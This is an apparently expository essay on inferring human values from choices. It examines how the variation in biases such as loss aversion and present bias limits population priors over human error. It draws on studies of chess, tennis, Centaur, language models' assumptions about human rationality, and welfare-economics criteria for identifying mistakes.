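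To see what this does to an inference about values, suppose a woman is just willing to stake a concert ticket on a coin toss. If she wins, she keeps the ticket and also gets a dinner, and if she loses, she gives up the ticket. Leaving ρ aside, her indifference means that

$$v(\text{dinner}) = \lambda \cdot v(\text{ticket})$$

If we treat loss aversion as an error, a λ of 1.96 means she values the dinner almost twice as much as the ticket, while a λ of 0.8 means she values the ticket 25 percent more than the dinner. In a population with about half its members on each side of λ = 1, the learner cannot infer which she would rather have. It would also do better to assume no bias (λ = 1) than the textbook value of 1.96, since the middle of the American distribution is close to 1.

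### Two kinds of risk taker

In *Risk and Rationality*, Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper (2010) analyzed how people weighted probabilities in three experiments with real money, two in Switzerland and one in China. They used a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types and estimates how each type behaves and how common it is. In all three experiments, about 80 percent of people clearly distorted probabilities, to varying degrees. The rest treated probabilities almost at face value and chose whichever option had the higher expected value.

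Types are built into a mixture model, so it will find them in any data. This result is more convincing because the model assigned nearly every individual to one type with a probability close to 1. If people were spread evenly between the two extremes, many would have been hard to place.

The average over such a population describes nobody in it. Suppose that four fifths of people treat a 10 percent chance as if it were 20 percent, and the rest treat it as 10 percent. A woman will pay up to 10 units for a 10 percent chance at a prize. The prize is worth 50 units to her if she belongs to the majority and 100 if she does not. A learner that used the average weight, 18 percent, would estimate its value to her at about 56 units, which is wrong in either case. The population prior should therefore have two peaks here, with four fifths of the probability under the one at 20 percent.

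Two peaks are better for the learner than a single broad peak of the same width, because the learner needs only a little evidence to identify which peak applies. It could watch her choose between a few lotteries with cash prizes, where it can take the value of the prize as given. Its remaining uncertainty about her would then be the variation within her type, which is small for the minority and larger for the majority, where Bruhin and colleagues found distortions of varying strength. Whether the classification holds for prizes other than money depends on how stable one person's errors are across tasks.

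### Many biases in the same people

Most experiments measure one or two biases at a time, so they cannot show whether people who make one error also tend to make others. If errors do go together, a learner could measure a person's general proneness to error once and adjust all its inferences about that person to match. Stango and Zinman tested this in *We are all Behavioral, More or Less* (2020) with a panel of Americans who answered questions about 17 biases, in surveys that took about an hour. Three years later, 845 of them answered the same questions again.

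The median person showed 10 of the 17 biases. Nobody showed all of them, and 95 percent showed at least six. These counts make people look more alike than they are, because two people with 10 biases each may share only three. Stango and Zinman also counted most biases in one direction only, so a person who puts too much weight on the future would count as free of present bias.

A person's background explained little of the variation in how many biases they had. Stango and Zinman adjusted for income, education, cognitive tests, personality, attitudes to risk and the effort people put into the survey. Before adjustment, the middle half of the sample showed between 53 and 71 percent of the biases they answered questions about. Afterward, the range was 56 to 69 percent. The number of biases varied more among the most educated people than between the most and least educated.

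The biases were only weakly related to each other. After correcting for measurement error, the average correlation between two biases was 0.13, rising to 0.25 for theoretically related biases, such as three kinds of overconfidence. Four tests of cognitive skill had an average correlation of 0.58 in the same people. People with better cognitive skills tended to have less of most biases but more loss aversion, and Chapman and colleagues found the same in their samples. So ranking people from more to less rational would not predict all of their errors.

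Psychologists have long explained the correlations among cognitive tests by a single underlying quantity, general intelligence. Stango and Zinman tested whether biases have a similar explanation. They used factor analysis, which searches for a few hidden quantities that could account for many correlations. One factor accounted for cognitive skills, as expected, but the biases needed more. In the working paper, Stango and Zinman used eight factors to summarize 29 measures, including skills and personality traits, though they admit that choosing the number of factors is partly an art. In the published version, they reduced 20 measures of biases and preferences to four factors: beliefs, decision quality, impatience, and attitudes to risk. The factors for beliefs and decision quality were strongly correlated with each other and with low cognitive skills.

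Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, found a comparable structure using different measures. They measured 21 behaviors, including generosity, overconfidence and several attitudes to risk, in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, whom they paid according to their choices. Six components summarized the behaviors. Most surprisingly, people seem to have two largely unrelated attitudes to ordinary lotteries, one connected with how much they would pay for a lottery ticket and the other with how much they would demand to sell one. A learner that measured a person's caution as a buyer could therefore infer very little about her caution as a seller. Economists call both risk aversion, and standard theories do not predict the split.

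These results make a population prior easier to write down but not much narrower. A learner could describe people with four or six numbers instead of seventeen or more, and so would need much less data. *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics* (Enke, 2024) reviews research that goes further and traces many apparently separate biases to a few general strategies for simplifying problems, such as settling for a rough and noisy approximation. If this is right, programmers could model the strategies and derive the biases from them. But people may use the same strategy to very different degrees, and the learner would still have to find out how much a particular person relies on it.

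### How much of the spread is noise

Part of the variation in all these studies comes from the tests. A participant may misread a question, press the wrong key or lose interest, and her score then differs from other people's even if her planner does not. If this noise is independent of her true score,

$$\text{observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{noise variance}$$

so a prior fitted to raw scores would be too wide. Testing people twice shows by how much, because a stable trait affects both scores while independent noise does not. Suppose that b has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people on each of two tests, and that the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance is then noise, and the true standard deviation is 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14.

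Random mistakes can also make people appear to have biases they don't have. Someone might consistently prefer $500 to $550 a year later, no matter when the year starts, but pick the wrong option by accident 10 percent of the time. On a two-question test, she would appear to have present bias if she answered the first question as intended and slipped on the second, which would happen 9 percent of the time. Someone with the same error rate who really has present bias must answer both questions as intended to show it, so the test would detect it only 81 percent of the time. The least common of the four main inconsistencies in the 61-country study had a rate of 13.8 percent, and such slips could account for a good part of that.

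Noise has the opposite effect on correlations, making related traits look less related than they are. If half the variance in each of two tests is noise, a true correlation of 0.26 will appear as 0.13. Stango and Zinman corrected for this by using repeated measurements of the same trait, as did *Econographics*, so careless answers alone don't explain the weak correlations between biases.

Most of the differences between people also seem to be real rather than measurement noise. Stango and Zinman counted people's biases in two surveys, and the counts varied almost as much among people whose count stayed the same as in the full sample. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in 2,000 people twice, six months apart, and found it about as stable as risk aversion and impatience measured by the same method. The results were similar when they left out the participants least likely to have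 been paying attention. Loss-tolerant people were also more likely to have gambled recently and kept a larger share of their assets in stocks, which is harder to explain as noise.

Some noise, however, belongs in the planner. If a woman slips as often in life as in a survey, her slips are part of how she turns values into behavior, and the learner should include them in β. People can differ in how erratic they are as well as how biased.

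### People who lack a common error

Some people differ from the average for reasons that researchers can identify. In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs reported on two people with rare damage to the amygdala, a small structure involved in fear and caution, on both sides of the brain. Both responded normally to changes in how much a gamble offered and how risky it was, but they showed far less loss aversion than similar people without the damage. Two cases cannot show how such injuries affect people in general, but they suggest that loss aversion depends on a specific mechanism, which a person can lose while the rest of her decision-making stays much the same.

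Autistic people may be less prone to certain biases. In a 2008 experiment by De Martino and colleagues, participants received money and could either gamble with it or take a sure option. The researchers described the sure option sometimes by how much participants would keep and sometimes by how much they would lose. Most people gamble more when the option is described as a loss, even though the outcome is the same. This framing effect was weaker in the autistic group. George Farmer, Simon Baron-Cohen and William Skylark found something similar in 2017 when participants chose between consumer products. Adding a clearly inferior product to a pair tends to push people toward whichever of the two it resembles, but autistic participants changed their choices less often.

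The framing experiment was small, with about 15 people in each group, and both results are differences between group averages. Autistic people also vary, so a diagnosis would shift the center of the learner's prior for these biases but not make it narrow. But the studies do show that a person can be atypical by being more consistent than others. If a learner expected the usual framing effect and corrected for it, it would misread the values of someone who didn't show that effect.

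Planning also varies with skill. In a study published in 2023, Bas van Opheusden, Wei Ji Ma and colleagues fitted a model of how people search through possible moves in a board game where players try to get four pieces in a row. They found that stronger players looked further ahead, both in the laboratory and in a large set of games from a mobile app. A prior over planning depth would therefore have to cover both beginners and experts, and allow for one person's depth to change as she practiced. If the prior assumed too little depth, the learner might see an expert pass up an obvious row of three to prepare two threats at once, and conclude that she did not care about winning.

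### How wide the prior has to be

Knowing a person's country or one of their other biases would narrow a learner's wide prior only slightly. If a fact explains a share s of the variation in an error, knowing it reduces the standard deviation of the learner's uncertainty by a fraction 1 − √(1 − s). Knowing a person's country would reduce it by at most 11 percent for the general preference for money now, and by 1 to 4 percent for one of the inconsistencies. Measuring another bias perfectly would reduce it by less than 1 percent if the two biases had the average correlation of 0.13, and by about 3 percent if the correlation were 0.25.

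Uncertainty about separate errors also compounds. Suppose a choice involves both a delay and a risk, and uncertainty about the person's error in weighing either one would alone make the highest possible value of a good a third greater than the lowest. The two factors multiply, so together they make the highest value 78 percent greater than the lowest.

A wide prior can still improve the learner's guesses on average. Let m be the average size of an error in a population and s its standard deviation. If the learner assumes that nobody makes the error, its mean squared mistake about people's errors is m² + s². If it assumes that everyone makes the average error, its mean squared mistake is s². The correction therefore removes a share

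$$\frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

of the total, but it makes the learner less accurate about anyone whose error is smaller than m/2 or runs in the other direction. If errors follow a bell curve, the figures are as follows.

| Average error compared with its spread (m/s) | Reduction in mean squared mistake | People the learner gets more wrong than before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% |
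| 2 | 80% | 16% |

Chapman and colleagues' results show roughly where loss aversion falls in this table. The error here is the logarithm of λ, which is zero for someone who weighs gains and losses equally. If it follows a bell curve, the share of loss-tolerant people determines m/s. Among students, 16 to 32 percent are loss tolerant, so m/s lies between about 0.5 and 1. For the general population it lies between about −0.2 and 0.1, so correcting for the average removes at most 3 percent of the mean squared mistake. Noise in the estimates of λ makes s look larger than it is, so the true ratios are probably somewhat further from zero. Even so, a learner that applied the students' average correction to the public would do worse than one that made no correction for loss aversion.

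A population prior would help more with biases that have a larger average and a smaller spread. Probability weighting may be one, since about four in five people clearly distort probabilities. For a bias like loss aversion, the prior mainly shows that the learner needs to measure the individual's own λ, using choices where it already knows how much that person values the outcomes.

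## Does an error model learned where goals are known carry over?

People's errors are easiest to measure in tasks where researchers already know the goal. Measuring many people this way could give a population prior over planners, which a learner could use in tasks where it does not know the goal.

This approach assumes that the goal researchers attribute to a person really was her goal, and that she makes the same errors in the new situation. Suppose a woman in an experiment is indifferent between $70 today and $100 next month. If a dollar is worth the same to her on both dates, her b, the weight she gives to later things, is 0.7. If she then gives up at most 70 units for a good next month, a learner using this b will infer that the good is worth 100 units to her.

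But she may have a bill due this week, which makes a dollar today worth 25 percent more to her than a dollar next month. Her $70 is then worth $87.50 of next month's money, so her b is 0.875 and the good is worth only 80. Or the learner's b may be right for money, but she may be more patient about goods. If her b for goods is 0.9, the good is worth about 78. Her choices in the experiment would be the same in all three cases.

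### Mistakes at the chessboard

Chess is a very good test case because players nearly always want to win, the rules don't change, and the website Lichess has recorded well over a billion games by players at every level. Chess engines, which play far better than any human, can estimate how much each move changes a player's chance of winning. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) counts a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points.

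They first tested whether weak players resemble a strong engine that looks less far ahead. They limited the engine Stockfish to 15 different search depths and found that its move matched the human's 33 to 41 percent of the time. Stockfish predicted people better at depth 15 than at depth 5, even though at depth 15 it played far better than they did. Shortening the search made the engine weaker without making its mistakes more human. So a learner that modeled these players as ideal planners with short horizons would have predicted their moves less well than one that assumed near-perfect play.

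Learning directly from human games worked better. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a neural network called Maia to predict the next human move, with a separate version for each of nine skill levels. The versions correctly predicted up to 53 percent of moves, and each was most accurate for players close to its own level. Players of similar strength therefore make mistakes that are regular enough to learn. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared Maia with later models on the same 884,049 positions.

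| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's skill | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

*Maia-2* (2024) points out that even the same player does not always make the same move in the same position, so no model could predict close to 100 percent of moves. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 predicted moves much better when they gave it the previous seven positions as well as the current one, presumably because people follow plans that can't be seen from the current position alone.

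Adapting the model to one person helps further if there are enough games to train on. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, further trained a version of Maia on a single player's games. On average, this raised accuracy at predicting the player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 52.8 to 58.0 percent for players with 40,000 games, but fell from 52.7 to 49.7 percent for players with 1,000 games, probably because the model overfitted the small sample. The adapted models could also identify which of 400 people had played a set of 100 games, with 98.3 percent accuracy using all the moves and 98.9 percent using only the blunders, so people's mistakes are at least as distinctive as the rest of their play.

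A later method, introduced in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), extends Maia-2 from skill levels to individual players and needs far less data about each new player. According to *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), it first learns from a pool of prototype players with about 2,500 games each, and can then adapt to a new player from as few as 20 games. Knowledge of other people's play replaces thousands of games by the player herself, which is what advocates of a population prior hope for. But the method never had to infer what any of the players wanted, because they were all playing chess.

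Even within chess, an error model can lose accuracy when circumstances change. Maia-3 learned only from blitz games, which last a few minutes, and only from moves made with at least 30 seconds left on the clock. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares it with a newer model that takes the clock into account. The newer model's move predictions were 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall and 4.92 points more accurate when players were critically short of time. Most of that 4.92-point advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the time information.

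The chess clock also complicates a player's goal. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out the fastest games because players make many more mistakes in them, sometimes on purpose to avoid running out of time. With four seconds left, a hasty move that loses a pawn may be the best way to win, but a learner that judged only the board would classify it as a blunder. A father playing his young daughter may not want to win. If he keeps leaving his queen where she can take it, a learner that assumes he wants to win will underestimate his competence, and may also do so when interpreting his other decisions.

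A model can also reproduce people's mistakes for different reasons. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low skill setting and the best move at a high one. A novice might blunder because she does not notice that a piece is under attack. But simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, including such threats, in the network's internal states with about 96 percent accuracy at every skill setting. At the low settings, the network represented the threat but did not act on it.

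This finding is about the network and doesn't establish what novices notice. That matters because the cause of a mistake affects where else it will occur. Someone who overlooks threats in chess might also overlook a risky clause in a contract, while someone who sees the threats and attacks anyway might read the clause and still sign. If a model predicts chess moves equally well under both explanations, we can't tell from it which behavior to expect with the contract.

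Jiao and colleagues could also correct the model's bad moves by retraining only the network's final layer. At the lowest skill levels, the retrained model chose the best move in 82.8 percent of the test positions, up from 14.4 percent. The retraining required the best move for each position in the training data. They could supply these moves because an engine can find them once it is given the goal of winning.

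### Where tennis players aim

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) inferred tennis servers' beliefs from a known goal and also tested whether professionals mix their serves in the best way. If they did, every serve strategy would give a server the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise she could gain by using the better ones more often. But for most elite servers, the researchers computed a strategy that would have significantly raised the chance of winning.

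Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, had analyzed nearly half a million serves in professional matches and reached a different conclusion. Men's win rates fit the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so. The findings may differ partly because Anderson and colleagues looked at strategies for a whole service game rather than individual points. So researchers can disagree about whether there is an error to carry over, even when the players are experts, the data are ample and the goal is agreed.

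Sandholtz, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, tested whether players pursue the goals they state. They asked eight university players to choose the best spots to aim their serves, marked those spots on the court with tape, and recorded 567 serves. They then estimated the center of each player's first and second serves in each of four target areas, which gave 64 comparisons. In 57 of them, the player's stated target was closer to the lines than the center of their serves was. The difference was largest on second serves, where missing the service box loses the point.

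A learner that took the tape marks as the players' goals would infer that some error pulls their serves toward the middle of the box, and would advise them to aim closer to the lines. If their goal is to win the point, the right advice is usually the opposite. In 44 of the 64 comparisons, the centers of their serves were already closer to the lines than the best target Sandholtz and colleagues calculated, though they were much nearer to it than the stated targets were. The experiment was small, and some players heard their teammates choose targets first, but it shows how a wrong assumption about the goal can reverse a correction.

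### Broader models of human choice

Psychologists have tried to predict choices across a much wider range of problems. Human choices are noisy, so a neural network needs a great many of them to learn from. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), David Bourgin, Joshua Peterson and colleagues first trained a network on artificial choices between gambles, generated by an existing psychological model, so that it began with what psychologists already knew about human error. They then adjusted it with a small set of real choices. The network predicted choices better than earlier methods on two standard benchmarks.

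The same paper introduced a dataset of over 240,000 human judgments on more than 13,000 problems. In 2021, Peterson and colleagues used nearly 10,000 such problems to compare theories of choice. In the theories that predicted best, the way people treated payoffs and probabilities could vary with the gambles on offer. A single curve for how people distort probabilities was therefore too simple, even for gambles over money.

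Tobias Thomas, Constantin Rothkopf and colleagues tested in 2024 how well such models carry over from one dataset to another. Participants in the large online dataset chose more randomly than those in an earlier laboratory study. Even when one gamble was better than the other in every respect, their choices were closer to an even split. A network trained on the laboratory choices transferred best to the online ones when the researchers added noise of the right form. The amount of error thus differed between the datasets even though the kind of task was nearly the same.

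The most ambitious model of this kind is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1, a general language model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly all of the experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models did. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the tasks, such as a new cover story or a third option added to the original two.

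Critics doubted that Centaur works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. Sebastian Musslick and colleagues had it generate whole sequences of choices without a real participant's earlier choices, and found that the sequences differed systematically from human behavior.

A test by Wei Liu and Nai Ding is more important for inferring values. They replaced the description of a task with an instruction to always give one particular answer. We would expect people to comply, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices participants had made under the original instructions. A model of a planner must change its predictions when the goal changes. In this test, Centaur was closer to the indifferent planner, which behaves the same way whatever the goal.

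Researchers have since extended the approach to more kinds of experiment. Akaash Kolluri and colleagues trained language models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. Their best model's predictions for studies it had not seen matched the distribution of people's answers 26 percent better than the predictions of the model they started from.

A learner could predict people's choices better and still not know which ones were mistakes. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) studies how people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Some people consider whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. A model that learns this rule may predict such a person's choices very well without showing why they ignore the number. They may be saving effort, in which case a helper should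 take the number into account for them. Or they may believe that a parent of four has no stronger claim than a parent of one, in which case the helper should leave it out.

Cousins and colleagues learn a separate set of rules for each person, because people simplify so differently that it is hard to find one model for everyone. They note that Bourgin and colleagues aimed for accurate predictions rather than a faithful account of how people think. Their own models predict kidney decisions at least as well as earlier ones and make it much easier to see what rule a person follows. Researchers can then ask whether that rule is a shortcut or a conviction, though a record of kidney choices is not enough to tell.

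### What language models assume about people

A learner might instead rely on a general language model, which is trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really Are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues asked five leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices from the large dataset of gambles. Under expected value theory, a person always picks the gamble that pays more on average. The models' predictions fit this theory more closely than people's real choices did. A learner that relied on these models would tend to mistake people's errors for preferences.

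The researchers also compared how language models and people infer someone's preferences from her choices. Their inferences were highly correlated, since people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. This is a problem for Armstrong's proposal to extract the assumptions that people share about each other. A machine with those assumptions would often infer the same preferences that we do, but it would also repeat our mistakes when we overestimate how well someone chooses.

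All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them several times. An experiment that Dmitry Dagaev and colleagues published in 2025 also suggests that language models overestimate human rationality. Their models played a game in which each player tries to guess a fraction of the average guess, so a player should guess lower if she expects the others to reason through more steps. Most of the models chose lower numbers than people do. Neither experiment included models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest ones still overestimate human rationality. The error may be avoidable, since further training on human choices made the language model behind Centaur much better at predicting them.

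### The same person in another task

A learner that has measured one woman's errors may want to apply that measurement to her other choices. Whether it should depends on how closely her errors in the two tasks are related. Let b₁ be her error in the task with a known goal and b₂ her error in the new one. Assume that both have the same average, m, and the same standard deviation, s, across people, and that their correlation is r. If the learner assumes that b₂ equals b₁, its mean squared mistake is

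$$E\big[(b_2 - b_1)^2\big] = 2s^2(1 - r)$$

If it ignores the measurement and assumes that she is average, its mean squared mistake is s². Carrying the measurement over unchanged is therefore worse than ignoring it whenever r is below 0.5. The best linear estimate moves only part of the way from the average toward her score:

$$\hat{b}_2 = m + r(b_1 - m)$$

Its mean squared mistake is s²(1 − r²). The table gives each method's mean squared mistake as a multiple of s².

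| Correlation between tasks | Assume she is average | Carry her score over unchanged | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

For example, suppose the average b is 0.7 and a woman scores 0.9 in an experiment. In a new task, she will give up at most 70 units for a later good. If we assume her b is still 0.9, the good is worth about 78 units to her. But if b in the experiment and b in the new task have a correlation of 0.2, the best estimate of her b in the new task is 0.74, and the good is worth about 95.

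The correlations seem to be low for attitudes to risk. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk taking. Their self-reported willingness to take risks was fairly consistent across questionnaires and stable over six months. Their behavior in experimental tasks was much less stable, and behavior in one task was a poor predictor of behavior in another. A learner could use the questionnaires instead, but someone who says she takes risks may be describing what she enjoys as much as any error she makes.

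A companion study by Andreas Pedroni and colleagues compared six methods of measuring risk preference in the same people. Neither people's absolute levels of risk taking nor the parameters estimated by fitting prospect theory to their choices were consistent across methods. This is also a problem for a population prior, which requires the distribution of errors to stay roughly the same across tasks, even if each person's errors change.

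Maria Eckstein, Anne Collins and colleagues found more mixed results in 2022. They gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session and fitted a similar model to each task. A person's randomness in one task helped predict their randomness in the others, but less well than if all three tasks had measured the same quantity. Their learning rate, meaning how far each new result changed their expectations, did not carry over. In some cases, learning rates rose with age in one task and fell in another.

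One reason may be that the best learning rate depends on the task. People should respond strongly to each new result when conditions change quickly, and weakly when results are mostly luck. Someone who adapts well will have a different learning rate in each case, so a learner would need to model how she adapts. Randomness carried over best in this study, but that does little for the proposal because a learner can average out randomness anyway.

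### From driving routes to designing cities

Christiano expected simple error models to work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, and a large application has since supported this expectation. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The inferred rewards included trade-offs between time, distance, hills and scenery, and using them improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Assuming that drivers are roughly rational does little harm because they repeatedly make similar choices and soon find out how long each trip took.

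He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behavior, as Maia-3 and Centaur have for chess and many laboratory tasks. His concern was the further knowledge needed to improve on human decisions. He thought inverse reinforcement learning in simple domains might be a building block for this, but that using it that way would take new ideas.

A city planner makes many decisions only once, and some of their effects appear decades later. She may fail to imagine how residents will use a street, or give too much weight to the loudest people at a public meeting. Experiments with gambles and delayed payments are unlikely to reveal how large such errors are. A closer test would be a city-building game with a published score, where the learner could compare each player's plan with the best one available. But the score's author would first have to decide how much a park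 is worth compared with a shorter commute, which is one of the values the learner is supposed to infer.

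## Who decides which regularities are errors?

In the example of the delayed good, giving less weight to later things was an error only because we assumed that delay does not matter in itself. If nearly everyone gives less weight to what happens next month, they may share a bias or a concern for the present that a helper should respect. A learner cannot find out which it is just by measuring the pattern, even in millions of people.

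Sometimes people choose differently at different dates, which seems to offer a way of catching the error. Suppose that in June, Beth will give up at most 70 units for a good that arrives in July. If she can make a binding choice about the same exchange in January, she will agree to give up as many as 100. Economists often model such behavior by assuming that at any date t a person ranks her options by

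$$U_t = u_t + b \sum_{k>t} \delta^{\,k-t}\, u_k$$

where u_k is what she gains or loses at date k, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and b is an extra reduction that applies to everything except the present. To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ be 1 and let the good be worth v. In June the price is immediate and the good is not, so she accepts any price up to b·v. In January both are in the future, so b applies to both and cancels, and she accepts any price up to v. With v = 100 and b = 0.7, the formula gives both of her answers.

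Beth's choices reveal the gap between 70 and 100, but several accounts of her values fit that gap. If the price is 85 and she agreed to it in January, a helper would act differently depending on which account it accepted.

| Interpretation | Worth of the good | Mistaken choice | What the helper should do in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| She gives too little weight to later things | 100 | June | Hold her to the agreement |
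| In January she underestimates how much the sacrifice will hurt | 70 | January | Let her withdraw |
| An immediate sacrifice really does matter more to her | 100 in January, 70 in June | Neither | Depends on which date counts |

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) discusses a reversal of this kind. One could trust Beth's January choice because she is then at a distance from whatever undermines her self-control. But one could also trust her June choice, because people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle which one to trust.

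Asking Beth which of her two choices to respect would not help either. She would have to answer before June, at a distance from the sacrifice, so her answer could not show that distance improves judgment. Someone would then have to decide whether to respect that answer, and so on without end. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests having a learner assume that regret is bad. If Beth refuses in June, she may well regret it in July, but by then she no longer faces the sacrifice, so her regret is also a judgment made at a distance.

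### Discarding choices made on bad information

Many economists evaluate people like Beth by setting b to 1, which means judging her by her January choices. Bernheim and Rangel wanted a criterion that would not overrule people's choices in this way. They count x as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If Beth's choices in January and June are the only evidence, she is better off with the exchange at any price below 70 and worse off at any price above 100. At prices in between, the criterion doesn't determine whether the exchange makes her better or worse off.

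Bernheim and Rangel prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, however erratic the person's choices are, and that no other criterion that always respects choice can settle more cases. But their criterion may settle very few. Suppose a woman's b is 0.95, each period is one day, and a good worth 100 units will arrive in 30 days. By one of their theorems, waiting for it is clearly better than taking something smaller today only if the smaller thing is worth less than 100 × 0.95³⁰, or about 21 units. Waiting is clearly worse only if the smaller thing is worth more than 95. The range in between is so wide because she might make the decision one day at a time. If she expects to settle for a bit less each day to avoid waiting until the next, she might take very little today. They acknowledge that with such short periods, their criterion may be useful for short-term procrastination but not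 for retirement saving.

To narrow the range, they would discard choices that a person made while misperceiving her options, provided that evidence other than the choices themselves shows the misperception. Suppose a man chooses x when someone describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by his choice of x. They define a mistake as a choice that a person makes while misperceiving her options and that her more reliable choices contradict. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We don't infer that they want to be hit, because they behave differently when they pay attention.

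Bernheim and Rangel apply the same test to addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain predicts rewards when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore rely on choices the person makes away from those cues. A learner could use such evidence too, but it would need to know much more about people than how they behave.

They suggest that if nearly all of someone's choices are unreliable, as in severe dementia, we could substitute the choices of otherwise similar people whose decision-making is sound. This resembles using a population prior, except that someone has first judged whose decision-making is sound. It doesn't help with Beth, because if she knows the price, the good and the delivery date in both months, no misperception justifies discarding either choice.

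### Starting from what people obviously want

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin assume more. They start with preferences that hardly anyone would dispute and use them to detect mistaken beliefs. They then use those mistakes to infer less obvious preferences.

Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives an example with a fair coin that has just landed heads three times. A woman can take a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, worth $105 on average, but she prefers one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, worth only $102.50. After three tails she favors heads in the same way, and if she has seen no tosses she takes the better bet. As long as a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, which is the gambler's fallacy.

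Suppose that after three heads she can choose between two bets. One gives her five oranges if the next toss is heads and five apples if it is tails. The other gives her four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and she prefers it. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she is accepting less fruit for a better chance of oranges, so she must like oranges more than apples. A learner that assumed she was rational would have to conclude that her taste in fruit or money depends on previous tosses.

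The method works well here because the coin's true odds are known and the assumption about money is weak. It is harder to apply when people disagree with their earlier selves. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anesthetics, predicts that she will, and then asks for them during labor. Her prediction may have been wrong because she underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare, or because she lacked the self-control to do what she really wanted, in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

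Kőszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behavior that would distinguish between such explanations. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Louis Giordano and colleagues asked people with long-standing heroin addictions how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. People who were not craving at the time offered significantly less than people who were. The dose and the future circumstances were the same either way, so some of them were probably misjudging their future situation.

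Similar evidence might show that Beth underestimates in January how the sacrifice will feel in June. But she might predict her feelings and behavior perfectly and still give two different answers, in which case she would have no false belief for the learner to correct.

Even when someone misjudges her own preferences, researchers have to decide when she understands them best. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a hungry person judges well what food is worth to someone hungry. For impulsive purchases, they think a person may judge better when she does not feel the impulse. Both assumptions are plausible, but they give opposite answers about whether to trust the January or the June judgment.

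They defend such assumptions by arguing that nobody can avoid them, even when studying perfectly rational people. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if death were her only option. No choice she could make would rule this out, so economists exclude it because it is absurd.

### Learning from people who choose consistently

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use other people's choices to help infer what a person prefers. In their example, 40 percent of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 percent do when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that making an option the default never drives anyone away from it, that the two groups of customers are alike, and that anyone who would choose the same way under both policies is choosing what she prefers. It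 follows that 40 percent want to share their data, 35 percent do not, and 25 percent follow the default.

Among the consistent customers, 53 percent prefer to share. The preferences of the rest are unknown, so the figure for all customers could be anywhere from 40 to 65 percent. Researchers can narrow this range by comparing consistent and inconsistent people with similar characteristics, but only if consistency and preference are unrelated among people who share those characteristics. In a study of enrollment in a workplace pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to join, so the consistent employees were not representative.

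Goldin and Reck also count the date of a choice as a possible frame, meaning a feature that affects choices but not preferences. If everyone has Beth's b of 0.7, people who choose consistently are a very poor guide to people like her. At a price of 85, people accept in both months if v is at least 121 and refuse in both if v is below 85. Everyone in between accepts in January and refuses in June. All of these people want the exchange if June is the mistake, and none of them do if January is. The share of consistent people who accept doesn't show which month is the mistake.

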